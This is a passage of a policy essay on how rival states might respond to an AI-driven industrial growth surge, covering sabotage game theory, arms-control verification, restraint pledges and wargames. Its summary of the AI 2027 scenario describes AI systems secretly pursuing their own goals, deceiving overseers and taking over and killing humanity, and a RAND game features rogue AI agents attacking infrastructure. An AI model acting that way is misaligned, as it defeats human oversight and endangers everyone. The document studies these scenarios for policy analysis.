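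Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory and reaches a bleaker result. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both would do better if they cooperated. Suppose each country gains 10 if neither sabotages the other, and 6 if both do. If only one does, it gains 12 and its victim gains 4. Each country then gains more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both end up with 6 instead of 10. In Root's model, too, cooperation produces the highest growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, the outcome that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice.

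Repeated play often makes cooperation possible in games like this, because a country that attacks today can expect retaliation tomorrow. With the payoffs above, restraint would be worthwhile as long as each side valued the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But Root finds that repeated play, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make competition worse. A surge could undermine restraint because fear of retaliation restrains the leader only while its rival can still retaliate, and both can see that this period may be short. Root finds more room for cooperation when he adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that escape control.

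Whether such a model fits depends on how likely sabotage is to lead to something worse. People playing the two governments in tabletop exercises have often chosen covert sabotage, and MIRI describes a fairly stable pattern in which both sides continue development more slowly. But MIRI also asks why there is so little sabotage in real life, where export controls remain the main way of slowing a rival. Governments may not yet believe the stakes are high enough.

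The critics at RAND want to make attacks pointless instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Burdette and Demelash also recommend spreading AI development over several protected data centres with spare capacity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that a rival would see heavy fortification as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

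Both sides may be right about different periods. A rival has little to gain from attacking data centres once the leader has finished protecting them, but while the work is under way, it has reason to attack before it loses the chance. Delaney expects the protection to take a lot of time, effort and money, so the dangerous period could be long. Leaders would do better to build protected data centres from the start than to begin in the middle of a surge.

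### When the target is a whole industrial base

The debate about MAIM mostly concerns AI projects. Late in a surge, a rival would instead worry about thousands of mines, power stations and robot factories. The American study of 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 cities would destroy only 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. In the Second World War, German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and the middle of 1944, despite heavy Allied bombing. It collapsed only after the Allies had crippled the country's fuel supply and transport.

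A fast-growing economy would also replace its losses quickly. If an attack destroys a fraction f of its capacity and the rest keeps doubling every T years, the attack sets the economy back by:

delay = T × log2(1 / (1 − f))

| Share of capacity destroyed | Delay, doubling every 5 years | Delay, doubling every year | Delay, doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 months | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
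| 35% | 3 years | 7 months | 8 weeks |
| 50% | 5 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| 90% | 17 years | 3.3 years | 10 months |

If the leader's economy doubles every year, an attack as destructive as the one American planners studied against the Soviet Union would gain the rival about seven months. To stop the economy from growing, the rival would have to destroy half of it every year, which would mean permanent war. The formula assumes that the attack hits all parts of the economy equally. Damage to a bottleneck, such as the power supply, could reduce output by much more than the bottleneck's share of capacity, though the leader would know this and protect it.

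Even if a strike and the retaliation did equal damage, the slower-growing economy would fall further behind because it would take longer to rebuild. Suppose each country destroyed half of the other's industry. A leader that doubled its industry every year would recover in a year, while a rival that rebuilt at 10 per cent a year would need more than seven.

If growth is accelerating, an early attack delays the leader far more than a late one. On the hyperbolic path described earlier, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last. Destroying half the economy at the start of that path sets the leader back two years. The same damage sets it back one year after the economy has doubled, and only three months after it has grown eightfold. An attack is therefore most effective when the surge has barely begun, but at that point the rival can't yet tell it from an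 ordinary boom. Better monitoring could prevent an attack on a country wrongly suspected of surging, but it would also let a frightened government recognize a real surge early, when an attack would cause the longest delay.

A rival that wanted to slow industrial growth would therefore be tempted to act against AI before the factories existed. MIRI suggests moving the red line earlier too, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe much more easily than the automation of research. States would then have to give up some harmless uses of AI along with the dangerous ones. The line would also be hard to enforce against a country that already had millions of chips.

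Once the factories exist, a limited strike would achieve little, and an effective one would be hard to distinguish from general war. Mueller notes that an attacker might hope to keep a cyberattack or small act of sabotage secret, but everybody would recognise a large physical attack. An attack on a third of a country's industry would kill many civilians, and the victim might well respond with nuclear weapons if it had them. If Fearon is right that an industrial lead gives little power over a nuclear-armed country, a nuclear-armed rival would risk more by attacking the leader's factories than by living with them.

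## Agreements and reassurance before the gap widens

An attack on a whole industrial base would probably achieve little or start a general war, so a rival that sees a surge coming has good reason to negotiate first. It could ask the leader to limit its growth, or to promise not to misuse its strength. The rival can watch much of that growth without permission, but it won't learn from satellites and trade data what the leader's computers and factories are for. Finding that out would require access that only the leader can give.

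### How much an inspector may see

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why governments so rarely grant such access. Rivals in an arms race would both save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet most never do. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a trade-off in inspection, which has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that it exposes the state to attack.

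Suppose inspectors would need to visit 60 of a country's 100 arms plants to be reasonably sure that it was keeping an agreement, but a rival that had seen more than 40 could plan a disarming attack. No number of visits would then satisfy both governments, even if both wanted the agreement. If better satellites reduced the visits needed to 30, any number from 30 to 40 would satisfy both.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes from a distance, so the Americans asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet government, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered three at most. In the end the two countries banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside. The suspicion of inspectors was reasonable.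 In the 1990s American intelligence officers used the UN inspections in Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, to eavesdrop on the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, and in 1998 American forces bombed some of those organisations.

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely both the economy and the armed forces depend on it. Warships are easy to tell from cargo ships. Reactors are harder to judge, but an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or submarines. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and both sectors use it widely. To check what a model is for, an inspector might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how the owner uses it,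 which would expose both commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail.

They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable. Members could require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on separate hardware or stay on isolated networks. Long-range missiles and space rockets offer a precedent. In the 1960s both used much the same kind of launch site. By the 1970s the armed forces had put their missiles in remote, hardened silos, while the space agencies kept their pads above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, though neither side did it to help arms control.

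A cartel would be hard to hold together during a surge. Vaynman and Volpe think one could work only if nobody could keep a secret lead for long, cheating brought limited gains, and reaching AGI first didn't allow a country to eliminate its adversaries. They expect the United States and China to stay roughly level. A rival that fears a surge expects to fall behind, so a cartel would have to form before the surge was under way.

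### Limits on computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out a technical way around the trade-off. A government would have to confirm that the other side's declared data centres were doing only what it claimed, and that it had no undeclared ones. The proposal has six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

- security features built into AI chips, which would keep a record of what the chips had done
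- network taps, which would copy the data passing between chips
- sensors, which would measure power use and similar signals to check that the declared work accounted for all of a site's activity
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Both governments would guard a small group of trusted computers that confidentially analysed the records from the taps and sensors. Ideally, an inspector would learn whether a developer had followed the rules but would not see the model.

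Layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Layers that rely on hardware protect secrets better, but a determined state could probably get around them until engineers have done much more research. Some existing chips might also need replacing.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went further and drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper for MIRI. The United States and China would run the treaty together, each with a veto. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that chips perform. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, American and Chinese inspectors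 would have to be on site and approve the work in writing. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site.

At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach the banned amount of training compute. Colossus 2 would take about half an hour at the same efficiency. One run of that size wouldn't be dangerous, but the site could do a run a thousand times as large in three weeks. A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Those deadlines are short for a treaty, but the agreement would still depend on having inspectors at the largest sites all the time.

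The draft treaty would require much of the exposure that Vaynman and Volpe think governments would refuse. Scher and colleagues justify this by the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, which both countries share. They accept that the United States would lose its lead and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Fear of being outgrown is a weaker basis for a treaty because only the rival has that fear.

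The draft also might not stop a growth surge. It restricts the training of new models and research into better ones, but allows people to keep using existing AI. If the leader's existing models could already direct factory workers and design robots, its industry could keep growing while the treaty held. Scher and colleagues recognise a similar problem with dangerous models. Once a developer has trained one, governments also have to control how people run it, which needs more intrusive checks.

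### Limits on industrial growth

A rival might instead ask for a limit on growth itself, such as a cap on the generating capacity the leader adds each year. The rival could check this largely from outside, and the leader could not cheat quickly because power stations take far longer to build than a training run takes to finish.

Such a ceiling could be enough to prevent a war. In the earlier bargaining example, war was the rival's best choice if the leader's output doubled every year, but a bargain was still possible if it doubled every two years. After three years under the ceiling, however, the leader's economy would have grown 2.8-fold instead of eightfold, leaving it nearly two-thirds smaller than it could have been. The naval treaty of 1922 required a much smaller sacrifice. The United States and other naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships, but their economies could grow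 as fast as before.

The leader could more easily accept a limit on weapons alone, but the rival would find such a limit much harder to check. Under a 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for years. They watched the gate and examined any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, so they could check what came out without seeing most of what went on inside. This worked because the missiles were many metres long, whereas a small attack drone could leave a factory in the same lorry as household goods. Vaynman and Volpe add that AI could let a government convert some civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months.

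The governments could make weapons production easier to recognise by agreeing on where it may take place. The leader might list the factories allowed to make armed drones and let inspectors watch their gates. A drone production line anywhere else would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The rival would still have to find it among thousands of factories, but a single photograph or defector could be enough to prove the violation.

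### Promises not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what the United States could do if it kept its lead. They define restraint narrowly, as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if powerful AI made that easy. They doubt that AI would give anyone such an advantage, but think other governments might attack because they feared it would.

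The main tool for reassurance is the costly signal, an action expensive enough to reveal something about a government's intentions or change its later incentives. Money spent in advance is almost useless because it doesn't help a rival tell a peaceful leader from an aggressive one. A peaceful leader would pay to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive one would pay at least as much, because it has more to gain from surviving until it can dominate everyone.

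A penalty for breaking the promise can work better. If an aggressive leader would gain V by using its advantage and lose m for breaking its word, it will keep the promise only if:

m ≥ V

The rival still wouldn't know what kind of leader it faced, but this would matter less, since neither kind would attack. It is difficult to make the penalty m large enough, however. Damage to its reputation is a weak penalty for a country that no longer needs anybody's cooperation, and voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

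Patell and Guest identify two problems that weaken all such signals. One, the power-shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today becomes small once the leader has grown. Suppose a country with an output of $30 trillion a year deposits $3 trillion with a neutral party and loses it if it attacks. The deposit is a tenth of the country's yearly output at first, but just over 1 per cent after output has doubled every year for three years.

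In the type-shift problem, the government's intentions change, either because new leaders take office or because the current ones grow to like having power. An economy that doubled every year would grow 16-fold in one American presidential term, so a president who promised restraint might leave a successor with far more power to break that promise. A long record of restraint would be only modest evidence that the promise would hold, because no government has ever been tempted by so rapid a gain in power.

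Forfeits could keep up with growth if they were something the leader continued to need. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could destroy or seize the chips. The share would have to stay large as the total grew, and the host would need to act before American forces reached the chips. This arrangement is also far outside normal security policy.

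A foreclosure guarantee would go further by making an attack difficult or impossible. A government might build AI that could not design decisive weapons, or that always refused to. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and other countries would need proof that no unrestricted system existed elsewhere. An AI that refused to help with weapons might still help build a successor that didn't refuse. It might also make discoveries with both civilian and military uses, which matters most in an industrial surge. A guarantee about the AI would not restrict factories the AI had already helped build.

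Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassurance when rivals are uncertain. A rival that only suspects it will face a decisive advantage may need just enough reassurance to decide against war, and only until it has caught up. But visible growth could reduce that uncertainty. Restraint as they define it would also let the leader outgrow everyone, so it wouldn't help a rival that feared economic irrelevance more than conquest.

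### Restraint or resilience

Mazarr would rely less on promises, and he accepts that the American and Chinese governments don't trust each other enough for pledges alone to keep the peace. His "Resilient Equilibrium" has four parts: formal commitments by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence on AI progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and a society that can absorb shocks. The last part, which matters most to him, includes spreading out and protecting AI sites, keeping the ability to retaliate, and preparing essential services to run in a degraded state.

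Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also centres on resilience. It calls for protecting the AI industry and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

The clearest difference is that Mazarr's plan relies on his expectation of gradual progress, while Frelinger and Mueller try to depend less on any one forecast. Rideout is also easier to begin, because the United States can protect its own data centres without anyone's consent, whereas mutual pledges need China's agreement.

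Both strategies fit a close race better than a surge. If the leader protects its data centres, a rival may give up on sabotage, but the rival has no less reason to fear what the leader will do later. The rival would feel safer if it were resilient itself, above all if its nuclear forces could survive an attack. A leader that wanted stability might therefore avoid building weapons that threatened those forces, as American planners sometimes did in the Cold War. And a rival can't follow Mazarr's advice to avoid falling decisively behind if the leader's economy is doubling every year and its own isn't.

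Karl Mueller, who also works on Rideout, points out in his chapter for the earlier volume that some of these measures conflict. A leader can reassure others by leaving its AI sites open to attack, or deter attacks by protecting them, but it can't do both fully. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's hostility but also give it better means of attack. He recommends starting with measures that don't interfere with anything else, such as being able to identify who carried out a cyberattack.

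### A share in the gains

The leader could also pay its rival to accept the surge. Suppose two countries each produce 100, and the leader's output doubles every year for three years while the rival's stays flat. The leader would then produce 800. If it gave the rival a tenth of that, the rival would have 180 and the leader 720, which is four times as much as the rival instead of eight. The rival would be 80 per cent richer than before the surge, and the leader would still have 7.2 times its original income.

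The payments could be shares in the leader's companies, cheap access to its AI, or trade on good terms. Mueller finds that rewards tend to work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Regular dividends fit that description, and a war would end them.

But the leader could end these arrangements too. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. This showed that a country can lose access to assets it holds abroad if the host government decides to block it. A rival whose income came from shares in the leader's factories would depend more on the leader each year.

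The rival would be safer if the leader's companies built robot plants on the rival's own territory. The leader could not easily take the plants back, and the rival would gain industrial capacity as well as income. This would shift some power to the rival now, which is harder to undo than a promise. It would also give the leader's companies property to lose in a war. But the leader would have to be willing to give away part of its lead. American policy on China is currently the opposite, since export controls now restrict even the advanced chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

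### The leader's declared aims

Rivals will compare any offer with what the leader says it wants. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which the White House published in January, takes its title from the period when industrial countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and considers whether AI could cause a second divergence. It says the Trump administration is "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance" and quotes the president's promise that America will win the AI race.

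The paper is mostly about investment, exports and deregulation. It proposes no threats and describes gains that partners can share. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, has members as different as Japan and Qatar. The European Union has committed to buying $40 billion of American AI chips, and the United Arab Emirates has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, partly in AI. Dominance in this sense could mean little more than a large market share, which would be compatible with restraint as Patell and Guest define it.

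A Chinese planner might read it less generously. The Council of Economic Advisers largely leave AGI out of their analysis, but cite an estimate that AI able to do every human task would raise growth to 45 per cent a year, enough to double the economy in less than two years. Alongside a stated goal of dominance, that figure looks like a plan to outgrow everyone else, even if nobody in the White House has made one. Mueller warns that foreign audiences notice whatever confirms their suspicions and believe actions over words. He advises a leading country not to exaggerate the military and coercive power of AGI, but notes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate it when seeking investors.

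Softer language would be easy to adopt but would probably achieve very little alone. Still, a government that wanted others to believe a promise of restraint that involved sacrifice would at least have to stop making statements that contradict it.

### What could be ready within a year

Governments have sometimes reached agreements quickly. The naval conference of 1921–22 took about 12 weeks. In 1963 negotiators finished the partial test ban less than two weeks after talks opened in Moscow, though they had been discussing a ban since 1958. New START took about a year to negotiate and was a nuclear treaty between two countries that had decades of practice in inspecting each other. The table gives a rough judgement of which measures a leader and a rival could start using within a year of deciding to try.

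| Measure | Ready within a year? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges not to attack AI sites, hotlines, notice of large training runs | Yes | Easy to break |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Yes | Nobody knows how well they would work |
| Ceiling on new power capacity, checked mostly from outside | Yes, in principle | Very costly for the leader |
| Inspectors at the largest known data centres | Possibly | Exposes secrets |
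| Listed weapons factories with inspectors at the gates | Possibly | Small weapons are easy to hide |
| AI chips held abroad as a forfeit | A small share | Needs data centres and a trusted host |
| New American laws on the use of force | Unlikely | Several similar bills have failed |
| Network taps, sensors and secure chips | No | Unfinished research, then installation |
| Protected and dispersed AI sites | Only partly | Years of construction |

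Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one type of hardware guarantee could take "several years" to develop. That might be soon enough if the leader's economy doubled steadily every year and rivals noticed early, because in the earlier calculation they had nearly six years of warning before a hundredfold lead. With accelerating growth, they had just over one year. The governments would then have to rely on the measures at the top of the table, which mostly depend on trust or on the leader accepting a large loss.

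As the leader grew, it would also become less interested in a deal. At the start, it might accept limits because the rival could still do it serious harm or might yet overtake it. After three doublings, it would have much more to give up and perhaps less to fear. The two countries could start developing and testing the hardware before a surge, or even an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the devices. That work would cost little compared with the data centres it might one day monitor, and it is the part of an agreement that governments would be least able to finish in a hurry.

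## What wargames and scenarios show

No government has yet had to decide how to respond to an AI growth surge, but hundreds of people have practised similar decisions in tabletop exercises. Players act as officials or company heads and discuss what to do in an invented crisis. Nearly all of these exercises concern a sudden advance in AI rather than years of industrial growth, so they are indirect evidence at best. But some put players in much the same position as a rival, where they hear that another country may be pulling ahead and have to recommend what to do without being sure it is true.

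### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND runs a large series of exercises called "Day After AGI". By late 2025 its researchers had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Rich Girven, who works on the project. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports having run hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format of RAND's games. Between ten and 16 people spend two hours in an imaginary meeting, often playing the American president's senior national security advisers. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Afterwards, RAND's analysts go through the notes to find the judgements that the players' advice depended on.

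The players therefore give their own advice, but RAND supplies some of the options. When all the players are American officials, RAND also decides everything China does.

The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to depicting a visible buildup. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), an earlier report in the same series, describes six runs of it. Players first saw intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claimed it had already reached AGI and asked for government support.

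Much of the players' advice depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up America's. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity would have traded some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Players also often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

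The same intelligence thus led some players towards confrontation and others towards a deal. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the risk of a preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI.

Players wanted help judging whether China's timetable was realistic, and physical evidence could have helped. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $200 billion would buy about 5 GW of AI data centres, more than five times the capacity of Colossus 2. American developers have taken at least a year from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, so a 12-month programme would have to rely mostly on sites that already existed or were well under way. Satellites could have found many of these. The $200 billion was also less than a third of what five American companies were due to invest in 2026.

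But players learned at the start what China intended, which a real rival might not know. A government watching a growth surge would more often know about the buildings but have to guess the intent behind them.

Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, shows how much can depend on that guess. A cyberattack takes control of drones, driverless cars and water and power systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and have begun taking over factories.

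Smith and colleagues found that players in all four runs first wanted to know who had caused the incident. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in a coalition against them. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down computer networks. A wrong guess would have been very damaging, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

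A rival that sees new factories has a similar problem, because they could serve a housing boom, a commercial robot industry or a rearmament programme, and each calls for a different response. In the game, uncertainty about further attacks made players favour more aggressive action. This is a weak reason to doubt that an uncertain government will wait for better evidence, since the players had just seen an attack on their own country. The players also looked for measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as protecting power systems and military communications. A government unsure about a surge could start with such measures too.

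Fifty people took part in the four runs. Only 17 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts, 15 of them junior. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, who may not react as a president's cabinet would.

RAND has also run games about the economy, but they focus on domestic problems. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job so fast that existing safety nets would fail. A government with that problem might slow automation, which would give its rivals more time, or it might want even faster growth to pay for benefits.

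### Games in which somebody plays China

Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game in which players act as governments and companies while AI develops over several imagined years. The players respond to each other as well as to the organisers. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe the patterns facilitators saw in 43 games over four years.

Players often spied on each other. Negotiations that began late in the game tended to fail, which supports the argument that a leader loses interest in a deal as its lead grows. Sides that were losing the race turned to military action, which looks like preventive war. The overall pattern resembles the mutual sabotage that Root derived mathematically.

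The game's design may have produced some of these results. The designers chose which technologies players could develop and what each would do, and those choices determined how much of an advantage a lead gave. They also wanted the game to teach people about the dangers of an AI race. And because a game has a last turn, a losing player can start a war near the end without facing the retaliation, while a real government in that position would expect to suffer for years.

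*Red Kraken*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two House of Representatives committees, from both parties, played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The scenario was set in 2027 and concerned cyberattacks. The agent, also called Red Kraken, was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. It may imitate Chinese hackers well, but past hacking operations are little help in predicting how China's leaders would react to an economy that doubled every year. CSIS suggests that future games should vary how much warning the players get, which would be very useful for studying a growth surge.

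The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises in which players act as the American president, China's leaders, the heads of AI companies and the AIs themselves. It held about 25 of them before publishing its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. The authors got ideas and objections from the exercises but still chose what went into the story.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

Kokotajlo and four co-authors wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They restarted the story from scratch many times. They first finished an ending in which the AI race continues, and later added a more hopeful one. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

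In mid-2026, China's leaders realise that DeepCent is about six months behind and that China has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. They bring the country's AI companies into one national effort and send most new chips to a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station. Some officials suggest blockading or invading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Chinese intelligence agencies prepare to steal OpenBrain's models.

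In the scenario "AI 2027", the American government could easily have seen China's Tianwan data centre from space, but it first attacks in response to a theft. In February 2027, China steals OpenBrain's newest model, and a monitoring system detects the transfer. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut the data centre off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

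By August 2027, AI is doing most of OpenBrain's research, and both governments understand that a lead of a few months could become decisive. American officials prepare plans to bomb Chinese data centres and to hand other American companies' computers to OpenBrain, and they discuss what an arms control treaty might look like. China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, while American companies have 70 per cent. China's leaders again consider action against Taiwan, but they are also increasingly interested in a deal.

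In October a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's latest model may be pursuing goals of its own. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to continue, and the story splits depending on what they choose.

In the race ending, the committee carries on. During 2028 both countries set up special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of robot factories with little regulation, and each country's fear of the other helps justify its own buildup. By the end of the year, the zones are making about a million robots a month, and their economy takes less than a year to double. In 2029 the two governments end their arms race with a treaty proposed by their AIs, which replaces both countries' systems with a shared successor. But the successor serves the AIs' goals. In 2030, once there are enough robots to run the economy without people, it kills nearly everyone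 with biological weapons. The robot economy keeps growing and spreads into space.

In the slowdown ending, the committee stops using the suspect model and brings in outside researchers. The government concentrates American computing capacity in OpenBrain, which builds an AI that people can control. China's AI has become superintelligent too, but it secretly has its own goals. In 2028 the American AI, which is more capable and has more computers, makes a deal with it, promising it resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. Robots and new technology then make people much richer, although a small group of Americans holds enormous power. By 2030 the Chinese government has fallen.

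Factories have little effect on the important decisions in either ending. The robot economy arrives after the intelligence explosion, the order that Davidson and Hadshar also expect, and by then both countries have extremely capable AI. The other's industrial growth doesn't prompt either government to consider war. Both countries also build robot zones at about the same time, so the growth isn't one-sided. The scenario therefore shows almost nothing about how a country with an ordinary economy would respond to a rival whose economy doubles every year.

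The deal in the slowdown ending is an extreme version of sharing the gains from growth. But the American AI makes that deal with the Chinese AI, and China's government loses power. Neither ending would give a Chinese official much reason to think the leading side would treat a rival well.

Some early details have also turned out wrong. In the story, Tianwan has enough power by mid-2026 for the world's largest AI data centre. In November 2026 the real site at Horinger, one of China's largest, was still far smaller than Colossus 2.

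A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has an 11 per cent chance. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, so it is more useful for examining whether each step could lead to the next than for estimating how likely the ending is.

### Using a story to test a plan

The AI Futures Project used its next big scenario, *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), for that purpose. In it, the United States and China adopt the project's Plan A and agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. The countries also deliberately enter what the scenario calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI computers.

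Larsen and colleagues recommend this plan but do not expect governments to adopt it. They do claim to predict what would happen if governments did. In their view, most AI policies stop looking workable when somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which the policy succeeds. The writer has to explain why each government signs, what it does when the other cheats and what its voters think.

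Writing out a scenario would be a good test of the agreements that might restrain a growth surge, because readers can notice a step that makes no sense without knowing how probable the scenario is. For a limit on power stations, the writer would have to explain why an American president accepted a smaller economy and why the next president didn't cancel the deal. If the leading country kept some of its AI chips abroad as a forfeit for breaking the agreement, the writer would have to choose the host country and explain why it would dare to seize them.

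*AI 2040* also conflicts with RAND's Rideout strategy. Larsen and colleagues want both countries' computers to remain open to attack, while Frelinger and Mueller want to protect them. A written scenario can show how either arrangement might work, but its authors decide what both governments do. A game with different people playing each government would be a harder test, because the players could refuse to cooperate.

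### Small samples and sudden crises

Even when players make their own choices, there are too few games to show how often something would happen. If nobody chose war in any of six runs, the true rate among similar players could still be as high as 39 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If nobody chose war in 43 runs, it could still be as high as 7 per cent. Both figures assume that the games are identical and independent, but RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs. Even an exact rate would only describe what players do in a two-hour meeting, which may differ a lot from what governments do over months. Girven describes RAND's goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

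Players also don't risk death or losing an election if they start a war. This could make them more aggressive than real leaders, or less aggressive, because they don't feel real fear. Leaders may also ignore a game's correct prediction, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

Games are much better at revealing confusion. If experienced officials in several runs ask the same question and nobody can answer it, their government probably needs to find the answer before a crisis. In Two Moonshots, players wanted to know how long they had to respond and what lasting advantages AGI would bring, which are also among the main unknowns in a growth surge.

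RAND's scenarios have seldom depicted an AI growth surge. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes ten exercises with 119 people about the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. The table compares the main games.

| Game | Number of runs | What the players face |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Reports of a Chinese AGI programme, then an American company's claim to have AGI |
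| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack by AI agents outside anyone's control |
| Viral Uplift (Shenk and colleagues) | 10 | A pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus |
| RAND's economic games (Sytsma) | 26 | Job losses and economic disruption at home |
| Red Kraken | 1 | Chinese cyberattacks |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | A race to develop advanced AI |

No published game appears to start with a rival's visible industrial buildup. The two-turn format would not suit one. A week passes between the turns of Robot Insurgency, and an economy that doubled every year would grow by only 1.3 per cent in that time, so players would have nothing new to react to.

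A game about a growth surge would need several turns, each a few months apart. The rival's players wouldn't know the doubling time and would receive figures nine months old, which would show about 60 per cent of the leader's current output if that output doubled every year. In some runs the growth would turn out to be an ordinary boom, so the organisers could count how often players attacked a country that posed no threat. The leader's players could offer terms, hide factories or exaggerate their progress.

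The organisers could then follow CSIS's suggestion and change only the warning time. Some groups might learn of the surge three years before the leader's advantage became decisive, and others three months before. If the groups with more time negotiated or invested while the others attacked, that would support the view that early visibility makes a surge safer. If the groups with more time also attacked, because the leader was still weak enough to stop, that would support the view that early visibility makes a surge more dangerous.
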